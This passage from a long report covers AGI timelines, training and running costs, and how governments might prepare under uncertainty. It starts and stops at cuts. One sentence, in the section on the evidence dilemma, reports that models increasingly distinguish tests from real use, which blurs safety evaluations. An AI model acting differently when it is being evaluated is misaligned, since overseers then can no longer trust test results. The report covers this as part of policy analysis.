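Someone who gives LLMs a 25% chance of being enough for AGI gets 17.5% + 7.5%, or 25%, while someone who gives them a 75% chance gets 52.5% + 2.5%, or 55%. Their estimates could differ by these 30 percentage points even if they agreed about chips, data, electricity and definitions.

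The 10% is as important as q. Kokotajlo told Patel that once AI has automated AI research, present weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly". If so, LLMs could soon find their own replacement, and the 10% should be much higher. Raising it to 40% would make the two totals 47.5% and 62.5%, only 15 points apart. By contrast, in the discussion that 张 reports, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten warned that AI may need an entirely new technique that present systems can't invent, in which case progress would stall. How much the backbone question matters to the date therefore depends on whether one expects AI to be able to invent such techniques.

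### How well past forecasts have done

#### Dates have moved by decades

In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus put AGI about 50 years away. By late 2024 the median forecast was 2031. The policy researcher Helen Toner, whom Ord cites, observes that a "short" timeline used to mean 10 to 20 years, which is now what many sceptics predict. The researchers in Grace's surveys shortened their forecasts by about 30% between 2022 and 2023.

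Individual forecasters moved even more. The AI Futures Project has reconstructed the median AGI dates of two of its members:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

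The oldest entries for Kokotajlo are guesses based on the probability he gave for 2040. His forecast changed direction again in April 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027.

New evidence should change a forecast. But a forecaster who expects to shorten a timeline next year should shorten it now, so good forecasts shouldn't keep moving in the same direction for years. The Metaculus timeline did, which suggests that its users reacted too slowly to progress. The AI Futures Project moved its median date later by three years and then earlier by about as much. These reversals look healthier, but their size shows how little the evidence constrains the date.

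The predicted date also depends on the forecasting method. Negele and colleagues describe a 2023 review by Epoch AI that combined forecasts of transformative AI in two groups. Forecasts based on explicit models had a median in the 2080s, while those based mainly on people's judgment had a median in the mid-2040s.

#### Tests against what happened

AGI forecasts can't be scored until AGI arrives, but shorter-range forecasts by the same kinds of people can. In the summer and autumn of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on long-term risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups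 underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares recent forecasts with results. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the LEAP panel expected. The best score had reached 94% by September.

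AI's progress on famous mathematical problems surprised people even more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Murphy and colleagues report that the LEAP experts were more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd notes that AI solved one in September 2026, with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. This early success fits the pattern of the other results, though it doesn't refute the LEAP experts' 60% forecast.

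Todd found that the heads of AI companies were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Assuming that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have worked well. *AI 2027* also predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace. Their team's August estimate was 70–90%.

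This record is a good reason to move forecasts of AI's test scores earlier, but a weaker reason to move AGI forecasts by the same amount, because AI can do well on a test long before it can do a job. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and GDP by now. The models' failures at Epoch AI's work also suggest that the last part of the progress to AGI may take longer than the mathematics would imply.

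#### A mistake in the panel's first report

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute mistakenly reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. LEAP had described slow, moderate and rapid progress by that date, and asked each panellist what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%.

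Critics pointed out that the probability of rapid progress differs from the share of panellists expected to call progress rapid. One expert might be certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone calls it rapid and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23%, although the first thinks clearly rapid progress is impossible. After a forum writer known as titotal published a detailed analysis, the Forecasting Research Institute reworded its report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario.

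Readers also complained that even the "slow" scenario had AI doing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and that panellists could not choose anything slower. One of the report's authors, speaking personally, replied that panellists only had to pick the closest match, so "slow" included everything below it. That is a fair defence of the question, but it means the answers are nearly useless for measuring how many experts expected progress to stall.

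Respondents to the AGI question in the 2026 survey directly estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree AGI exists. The first problem therefore doesn't affect this question, and the correction doesn't undermine the 80% figure.

### Whether disagreement justifies a broad distribution

Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and they bring evidence from fields that no one person has mastered. Someone with a narrow forecast would have to be almost sure that they see the matter more clearly than everyone who disagrees. When someone disagrees with an equally good judge, Ord says, the other judge is right about half the time. The experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. In those that Epoch AI reviewed in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

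If you give every expert's forecast equal weight, the variance of the combined forecast is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their central estimates. Murphy and colleagues found that these two variances were about equal across LEAP's questions. If that holds for AGI dates, the combined forecast has twice the variance of a typical expert's and a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large, so an expert who took the others seriously should widen their own forecast by around 40%.

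Superforecasters and academic researchers have repeatedly underestimated AI, so their late dates probably deserve less weight, but even unequal weights leave a broad forecast. Suppose one view gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2030 and another gives 10%. If you trust the first four times as much as the second, the combined chance is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%, which leaves a 26% chance that AGI comes later or never. To get a narrow distribution, you would have to ignore the second view almost completely.

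Forecasters also influence one another, and many of those who shortened their timelines in November were reacting to the same METR report. Because these changes are not independent evidence, agreement among the forecasters is a poor reason for confidence, which favours a wider range of possible arrival dates. Tadepalli suspects that people react more strongly to signs of fast progress than to signs of slow progress. He points out that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals in public models, which would be surprising if better internal AI had given those rivals a decisive lead.

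A better objection is that forecasters disagree partly because they define the event differently. Ord forecasts transformative AI and the LEAP panel forecasts AGI, so combining their forecasts doesn't produce a distribution for either event. Ord says that forecasters must make sure they are talking about the same thing. The range of dates would narrow somewhat if everyone forecast one precisely defined milestone, but the AI Futures Project's August forecasts suggest that much of it would remain.

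A single broad curve can also hide what the forecaster thinks. In the example about LLMs, the person with a 55% chance of AGI by 2035 has two forecasts, a fairly early one if LLMs suffice and a late one if they don't. Publishing both would show readers which evidence should change the overall probability, and would make the forecast easier to test. An interval from 3 to 100 years will contain almost any arrival date, so Ord would deserve little credit if AGI arrived within it. *AI 2027* predicted abilities and revenues for particular months, so people could say within a year how wrong it was.

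Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. That looks low given the autumn's results and the repeated underestimates, so the early years should get more probability, but the later ones shouldn't be ruled out. If Tadepalli is right about the size of the speed-up, or if LLMs lack something that AI researchers can't quickly supply, arrival in the 2040s is still quite possible.

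In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project expected another year of evidence to reduce its uncertainty about the date on average, but warned that the evidence could increase it instead. If progress in 2027 is disappointing, forecasters could end the year less sure of the date than they are now, because compute and research staff will probably grow more slowly in later years, and the same amount of remaining progress would then take longer.

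## How uncertain the cost of AGI is

When AGI arrives depends partly on how much it costs and who will pay. People who name a price may mean the training run that produces the finished system, the whole research programme behind it, the data centres it needs, or the cost of using it for an hour of work in place of a person. These prices differ enormously even for existing systems. They are far less certain for AGI, because nobody knows how much computing it will need, and the price of a given amount of computing falls every year.

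### What AI costs now

#### The final training run

The final training run produces the version of a model that a company releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate its cost from the number of operations and the rent for the chips:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second, about 10¹⁵ for an Nvidia H800, and utilisation is the fraction it achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. A run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and text, would then cost between about $70 million and $340 million. Outsiders usually don't know the number of operations used for the newest models, and even when they do, the cost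 is uncertain by a factor of almost five.

Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of all the models OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025 cost a total of about $500 million. Sevilla and colleagues thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030. Under Denain and Wu's mid-range assumptions, that run would cost about $500 billion. If the computation chips provide per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.5 each year, its cost in 2030 would fall to about $100 billion.

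#### The research programme

Before a final training run, a company tests ideas on smaller models, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about 10% going to final runs. Two smaller Chinese companies disclosed their spending on research computing when they went public. MiniMax spent $141 million in a year, an estimated 23% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, an estimated 12% of it on final runs. The totals come from company accounts, but the shares are rough. For example, one MiniMax video model could plausibly have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

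A company can spend less on the final training run and more on the programme as a whole. Epoch AI thinks this happened with GPT-5, whose final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

If most of the money is spent finding out what works, the first AGI could cost far more than the second, because a rival could copy the successful method and skip the failures. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs, which fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't fit it, so the evidence from these companies is thin.

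Spending has grown since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That sum also covers serving customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If that split holds, research compute would cost about $25 billion in 2026, not counting salaries. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

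#### Chips, buildings and power

A typical AI data centre that draws one gigawatt costs an estimated $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The $38 billion is close to the sum of about $35 billion that a group of investors was seeking to give Anthropic just over one gigawatt, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026).

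If everything in the data centre lasted five years and there were no interest to pay, a year's use would cost $8.5 billion (38/5 + 0.9). A training run that used all of it for three months would cost about $2.1 billion. One person could therefore put the cost of the resulting model at $2 billion by counting only the run, another could put it at $38 billion by counting the whole data centre, and both would be right. The two figures can't be added, because the cost of the run already includes part of the cost of the data centre.

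Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecast that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates total investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's very large data centres had a capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024 and will have 62 to 108 by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median LEAP expert expects 92. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the increase of 56 gigawatts from 2024 to that median forecast would cost about $2.1 trillion, although some of the new data centres will not hold AI chips.

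#### An hour of human work

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a METR chart to estimate the cost of having AI agents do work that takes a person an hour. At each model's most economical task length, the cost ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with at least $120 for a human software engineer.

Agents cost much more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On 90-minute tasks, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success and checking the result cost nothing, an hour of successful work would cost $700.

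Ord published this in December 2025 and calls it moderate evidence that the hourly cost is rising. But the OpenAI prices were partly guesses and may be several times too high. He also compared a few models instead of plotting cost against release date. His figures show that pushing a given model to its limit is expensive, but they don't establish that each year's best model costs more per hour than the last.

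### Attempts to price AGI

#### Cotra's estimate from the brain

The best-known attempt is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train transformative AI and used biology to set low and high estimates. A human brain does very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ in the 10⁹ seconds it takes a person to reach the age of 32. At the other extreme, training might take as much computation as evolution did. If all the animals alive at any time together did about 10²⁵ operations a second, the total over about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution would be about 10⁴¹.

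The estimates based on a human lifetime and on evolution differ by a factor of about 10¹⁷. Under Denain and Wu's mid-range assumptions, a dollar now buys about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. At that price, the computation in a lifetime would cost about $2.5 million, and the computation in evolution would cost about two billion times the world's yearly output. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on what it might take to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain, and got a median date of about 2050.

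The bottom of the range has since proved too low for the methods of the time. GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times the estimate for a human lifetime, and scored only 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. But Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two or three years, which reduces it by a factor of about 5 over six years. At the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues report, the reduction is a factor of about 730, so this assumption alone changes the estimated cost by a factor of more than 100.

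#### Amodei's price and date

In a January 2025 statement that Forethought quotes, Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and "tens of billions of dollars (at least)", and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

He mentioned chips, which suggests that he was pricing hardware. At the end of 2025 OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts and had the computing power of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. At that ratio, the computing power of a million H100s requires about 1.1 gigawatts of data centre capacity, which costs roughly $40 billion to build. Epoch AI's median estimates put OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all above the equivalent of a million H100s by the end of 2025.

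So three companies had probably met Amodei's minimum a year before December 2026, and none has released a system that fits his description. He could still be right, because he said "at least" and 2027 is still to come. But a minimum is of little use to an investor, because the final cost could be ten or a thousand times as large.

The cost in the *AI 2027* scenario is similar. Its fictional leading company has spent about $100 billion on data centres, and is building more, over a year before AI takes over its research. Real companies are now spending on that scale.

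#### Why better data won't narrow the range much

Better accounting would narrow estimates of what companies spend now, but it can't show how much compute AGI needs, since scaling laws predict only a model's error.

The price of AGI also depends on the year, so an estimate without a date is nearly meaningless. If better chips and algorithms keep multiplying effective compute by 4.5 each year, a system that would cost $1 trillion to train today would cost about $2.4 billion in four years.

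If AGI needs a new idea, the largest cost, that of finding the idea, may be impossible to estimate. Testing it could be cheap. The larger transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) was trained on eight chips for three and a half days, or about 670 chip-hours. But nobody in 2015 could have obtained the transformer just by paying for 670 chip-hours. More money pays for more researchers and more attempts, which can shorten the expected wait, but it doesn't determine how many attempts will be needed.

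### How fast running costs fall

Developers can often raise a model's performance by spending more each time it runs. ARC Prize reported in December 2024 that o3's score on the first ARC test rose from 76% to 88% when it used 172 times as much compute. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on reasoning models, contrasts this higher spending with how quickly the price of any given level of performance then falls. The first AGI might likewise reach human level only at a price almost nobody would pay, and become affordable later.

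In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% on a doctoral-level science test at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

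The cost falls fastest for new abilities. When a model first reaches a score, the cost of reaching it is falling at a rate of 75-fold a year, which slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge extra until competitors catch up.

Other measurements give very different rates. Epoch AI had earlier found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

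In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year, but prices adjusted for the quality of the models on sale fell by about 52%, or 2.1-fold. This is less than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold, probably in part because they follow only the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Zhu's estimate also depends heavily on which tests are used to measure quality. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the price index enough to turn a 52% yearly fall into one of about 20% or 70%, depending on the direction of the change.

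Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens, which cancelled out the lower price of each token. The 13-fold fall benefits customers who are content with last year's performance, so a customer who always buys the newest model may never see it.

How fast the cost falls matters greatly if the first AGI is expensive to run. If it costs 100 times as much as a person for the same work, and its cost falls by a factor of r each year, it matches the person's cost after ln 100 ÷ ln r years.

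| Yearly fall in cost | Source of the rate | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, fixed test scores | 1.8 |
| 4-fold | Genewein and colleagues, better chips and algorithms only | 3.3 |
| 3-fold | Close to the slower mathematics test | 4.2 |
| 2.1-fold | Zhu, prices adjusted for quality | 6.3 |
| No fall | Zhu, price per completed task | Never |

The LEAP definition of AGI limits the system's cost to five times that of human labour. The system would qualify after 1.2 years if its cost fell 13-fold a year, and after 2.7 years if it fell threefold a year. Two people could therefore date AGI months or years apart for the same system.

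Even when an AI agent's computing costs the same as human labor, its finished work costs more. A reader called Mira pointed out under Roodman and Bye's article that customers also pay for retries and for the person who approves the result. Suppose a task takes an engineer ten hours at $120 an hour, an agent succeeds half the time, and checking each attempt takes an hour. Checking then costs $240 on average, a fifth of the engineer's price, even if the agent is free. Cheaper chips wouldn't reduce the cost of checking, but more reliable models would.

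A shortage of chips could also keep the price high. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of today's frontier agents at once. If each AGI agent needed 100 times as much memory, it could run at most 1.7 million, and employers would bid against one another for them. Demand already raised the hourly rent of AI chips by about 30% in early 2026.

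### How money affects the date

AGI will first be built when its falling cost comes within some developer's growing budget. The table shows how long that might take if today's largest training run costs $1 billion (an invented but plausible figure) and the cost of getting the same result keeps falling 4.5-fold a year. Each row assumes that AGI needs a different multiple of that run's effective compute.

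| Effective compute needed | Wait with $10 billion for one run | With $100 billion | With $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as much | 3.1 years | 1.5 years | None |
| 1 million times | 7.7 years | 6.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 1 billion times | 12.2 years | 10.7 years | 9.2 years |

Ten times as much money brings AGI forward by 1.5 years, while a requirement 1,000 times as large delays it by 4.6 years. Uncertainty about what AGI needs therefore affects the date more than uncertainty about budgets does. But investors also pay for the experiments that improve algorithms. If a shortage of money slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, each tenfold cut in the budget would delay AGI by 2.8 years instead of 1.5.

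#### Whether investors are tiring

In August 2026, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Two months later, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) reported growing fear and exasperation among the lenders financing the boom.

Events since then support both of them. The analyst Nick Patience notes that the chip maker Nvidia will now support smaller cloud companies only once they have their own financing and capacity running. Yet Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, more than the $70 billion in compute commitments that fall due over the following 12 months.

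Weaker companies find it harder to borrow. Patience adds that the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yield around 15%, and that up to $44.6 billion of Anthropic's planned capacity depends on financing that the supplier Nscale has yet to find. At 15%, the first year's interest on a $38 billion data centre would be $5.7 billion, compared with $2.3 billion at 6%. With the five-year lifetime assumed earlier, this would raise the data centre's yearly cost by about a third, so nervous lenders raise the cost of AGI as well as delaying it.

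A credit squeeze would probably take a year or more to affect AI progress. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's computing arrangements that either side may be able to end or that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals. Only $4.3 billion of that falls before October 2027, so a squeeze would mostly remove capacity planned for 2028 and later.

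In April, Axios cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because of its heavy spending on compute. Amodei had warned in December 2025 that some companies "pull the risk dial too far". In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, Kim takes this remark to be about OpenAI.

Investors' money also holds down the price of using AI, as Nils Lehr argued in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. But if AI companies had to double their prices to break even, the increase would reverse less than four months of price declines, assuming prices fall 13-fold a year. Subsidies of that size can't explain most of the decline.

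#### When spending has to slow

Even with willing investors, the leading developers can't keep increasing their compute at the recent pace for long. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The leading developers' compute has grown faster than that because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years.

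After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold yearly growth would then require investment to more than double each year, even with better chips. Investment that doubled yearly from $1 trillion in 2027 would reach $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

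Revenue from AI could fund some of its growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and a system close to AGI might earn far more. AI companies would then need investors least when their costs were highest. But the big cloud companies were on course to invest more than their operations brought in by the third quarter of 2026, so for now the expansion increasingly depends on borrowing and selling new shares.

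If investors pulled back for a long time, progress wouldn't stop, because companies would keep the chips they have, and flat spending would still add more. But AGI would become less likely to arrive in the next few years and more likely to arrive in the 2030s or later. Forecasts would change most for people who think AGI needs far more compute than today's systems use.

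## How to prepare when neither the date nor the cost is known

Governments and organisations have to prepare for AGI under deep uncertainty, which means that informed people cannot agree on the probabilities that a decision depends on. A town deciding how high to build a flood wall can consult a century of river levels, but there is no comparable record for AGI, and good forecasters disagree about its date by decades.

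A natural shortcut is to plan for the median year. This usually fails even when everyone accepts the same forecast, because being late costs more than being early. Suppose a government wants certain defences in place before AGI arrives, and each year without them after that date costs four times as much as each year of maintaining them too soon. The best year to be ready is the one by which the chance of arrival reaches

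cost of a year too early ÷ (cost of a year too early + cost of a year too late) = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%

The median is the right target only if preparing too early and preparing too late are equally bad. In the LEAP experts' forecasts, the chance of AGI reaches 20% in about 2039 and 50% in the late 2050s. If a government needs to be ready by the 20% date, aiming for the median would make it almost twenty years late. In Ord's forecast of transformative AI, the 20% date is about 2031 and the median is 2038.

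The formula still needs a forecast, and these two forecasts give different answers. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) warns that deep uncertainty leads either to gridlock, because people can't agree on the assumptions, or to overconfident plans that fail when the future turns out differently. It recommends robust decision making, in which planners test each option against hundreds of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. Here is a small example with invented costs in billions of dollars. Regret is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for the same future.

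| Plan | Cost if AGI comes early | Cost if AGI comes late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 5 | 60 |
| Start a crash programme now | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| Start small and expand if progress is fast | 55 | 15 | 15 |

The third plan isn't the best in either future, but it never costs over $15 billion more than the best plan. Planners can work this out without agreeing on the odds, but they do have to agree on the costs. If starting small cost $80 billion in the early case, the crash programme would have the smaller maximum regret.

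### Two common errors and the evidence dilemma

Ord's essay for Forethought describes two mistakes he thinks are common in policy. One is to pick whichever credible date suits you. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual, because experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt. The other is to wait until the date is clearer. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until AGI is almost here, when only blunt, hurried responses will be left.

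The case for waiting is stronger than Ord's account suggests, because early rules can be bad. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is worse because major laws usually take years, while the best AI systems change from month to month.

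Some early measures avoid much of the dilemma because they are meant to produce evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on policymakers to increase transparency and reporting by the leading developers. According to Bengio and colleagues, China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce such measures, including safety evaluations, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. If a reporting rule proves useless, a government can repeal it and lose little.

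But more reports don't guarantee better evidence. Bengio and colleagues also found that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a government that waits for clear test results may see them become less clear as the models improve.

### No-regret measures

A no-regret measure is a step worth taking whether AGI comes early, late or never. On 18 September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute brought together about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society in the US Capitol to look for such steps. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants disagreed about timelines and even about whether "AGI" was a useful term, but broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthened the case for planning early. The resulting policy options include government capacity to test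 AI systems, secure channels for companies to report incidents, and a coordination hub modelled partly on the US National Counterterrorism Center.

A good test of a preparation is whether a government would buy it even if it knew AGI would never come. Cyber defence passes easily. In November 2026 an attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and the government thinks its speed and nature suggest that the attackers used AI tools. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) promises a law that toughens security rules for health, energy and water services, covers data centres, and makes organisations report serious attacks within 24 hours. The budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Most of these measures would also be useful against human hackers with today's tools.

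The coordination hub does less well on this test, because a hub for advanced AI risk would have much less to do if AI progress stopped tomorrow. "Low-regret" would therefore be a more accurate description. Even cyber defence uses money that could pay for nurses.

The larger weakness is that people agree on these measures partly because they are modest. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies even if a new risk never appeared. It also asks what practical safeguards, if any, could constrain a superintelligent system. A government that bought only the measures worth having in every future would spend its money well but might still be unprepared for the most dangerous one.

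### Hedging towards early arrival

Hedging means accepting some regret. Ord recommends giving early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. There are also probably fewer people working on AI safety and governance now than there will be later, so each person's effort adds more now.

Suppose a government divides a budget among preparations for early, middle and late arrival of AGI. It puts their chances at 20%, 40% and 40%, and thinks a given effort does 3 times as much good if arrival is early, and 1.5 times as much if it is in the middle, as it does if arrival is late. If returns diminish so that each doubling of spending on a case adds the same benefit as the last, the best share for each case is proportional to its chance multiplied by the value of effort in that case.

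| Arrival | Chance | Value of effort | Chance × value | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 3 | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| Middle | 40% | 1.5 | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| Late | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 25% |

Early arrival gets nearly twice the share that its probability would give it, but most of the money still goes to the other two cases. Without diminishing returns, the government would spend nothing on late arrival, because every pound would do more good elsewhere. If returns diminished more slowly, with benefits growing as the square root of spending, late arrival would get about 18% and the other two cases about 41% each.

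Negele and colleagues propose a hedge of this kind for Europe. They want the President of the European Commission to order an AGI Preparedness Report, led by a politically powerful author and due in about six months. It would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI without losing its independence, how its institutions can cope with rapid change, and how it can support international stability. They argue that preparing for fast progress builds capacity that stays valuable if progress slows, while preparing only for slow progress would leave Europe "dangerously exposed".

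That is convincing for skilled staff and faster decision-making, which a government can use for other purposes, but less convincing for large purchases. Negele and colleagues warn that hundreds of billions of euros spent on data centres and energy could be wasted if the technology changes direction, and they list waste from premature preparation as a problem for the report to address.

A plan can also fail because nobody carries it out. The proposed report is modeled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. A year later, European institutions and governments had fully implemented 43 of its 383 recommendations, or 11.2%. Negele and colleagues reply that Draghi's report changed the terms of the debate. That is an achievement, but a changed debate would offer little protection if AGI came early.

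Hedging can also turn into planning only for an early date. Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be doing this. A book takes about five years to go from first plan to real influence. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value, and at a 50% chance it keeps half. Founding a research field or training students can have large enough benefits to be worthwhile even after such a discount. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

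### Acting on agreed signs

A government or company can agree in advance what it will do if a particular sign appears, instead of deciding now how much to do. AI developers call this an if-then commitment. For example, a developer can commit to restricting access to a model if the model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of the frameworks include such conditions. Bengio and colleagues report that the frameworks differ in the risks they cover, the thresholds they set and the actions that follow. There is little evidence about how well the frameworks work, and a company that delays a release for safety can lose customers to one that doesn't.

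Governments could also act when they see certain signs. Negele and colleagues suggest that the EU might switch to faster decision-making when models can work autonomously throughout month-long tasks, when AI widely disrupts labour markets, or when someone credibly demonstrates that AI could be misused catastrophically. The Federation of American Scientists similarly prefers signs of this kind, such as AI automating much of research and development, to scores on academic tests.

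The first of the European signs may be close. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from GPT-6 Astra's one working week to a working month around the middle of 2027. METR usually measures task length at a 50% success rate, which is too low to count as sustained autonomy, so the sign itself would probably come later. Even so, the Commission might have little more time than it would need to write the preparedness report.

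A sign is useful only if it comes early enough for the response. If task length doubles every d months and a response takes L months, the response has to start when the length is smaller than the critical one by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If d is 3.6, the factor is about 100 for a law that takes two years. To have that law in force when models manage month-long tasks, legislators would have to start when models manage tasks of about 1.7 hours, which METR estimates they reached in spring 2025. The factor is only 1.2 for an order that an agency can issue in a month. So legislators should grant the agency its powers before the sign appears and have them take effect when it does.

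The US government has already intervened before individual releases. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, July 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess its abilities. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models because of their cyber capabilities. Officials can therefore act between one model and the next. But when requests are made case by case, developers can't predict what will prompt the next request, and a later administration could stop making them.

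Signs also have to be visible to people outside the company, which may know about a new ability months before anyone else. Britain wants to address this during its presidency of the G20 in 2027 with an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails":

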